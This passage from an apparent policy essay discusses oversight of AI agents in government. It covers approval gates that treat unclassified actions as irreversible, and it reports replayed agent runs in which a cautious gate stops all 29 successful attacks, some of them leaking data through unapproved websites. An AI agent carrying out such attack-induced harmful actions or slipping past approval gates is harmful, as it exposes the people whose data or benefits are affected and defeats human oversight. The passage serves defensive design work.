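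They may also claim that a person made the decision. But OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* states that human oversight does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category. Someone must independently review the result and supply the reasons for the decision. A supervisor who looks at a few dozen names on a list of 20,000 would not meet that requirement.

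### Treating unclassified actions as irreversible

A stricter safeguard is Waghmare and Sufi's default, which treats an action as irreversible until someone classifies it. This gives an agency a reason to classify its actions, because unclassified ones have the longest delay.

The researchers replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs by AI agents and counted how often a safety gate would have required approval. A cautious version of the gate treated visits to unapproved websites as possible leaks, and therefore as irreversible, once the agent had read any data. It required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,891 for a looser version that treated those visits as ordinary reading. The researchers also tested 29 runs in which an attack had succeeded and they could trace the harmful action. The cautious version would have stopped all 29, and the looser one 18.

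Stopping 11 more attacks took only 13 extra approval requests, because the gate already required approval about 1.6 times per run. An organization that had classified none of its tools would face many more requests. Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings put 333 of 536 tools, or 62%, in the class with no outside effect, and without such ratings the default would make people approve those too.

Suppose a government agency takes a million actions a year and has not classified 2% of them. If an independent decision costs $150, reviewing those 20,000 actions costs $3 million. Classifying nine-tenths of them as safe to carry out at once would reduce that to $300,000, plus the cost of the classification. If some of the unclassified actions were emergency payments, the delay would be a bigger problem than the cost. The strict default should therefore apply to actions that take something away from a person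 or reveal something about them, while an unclassified payment to someone in urgent need should go out provisionally.
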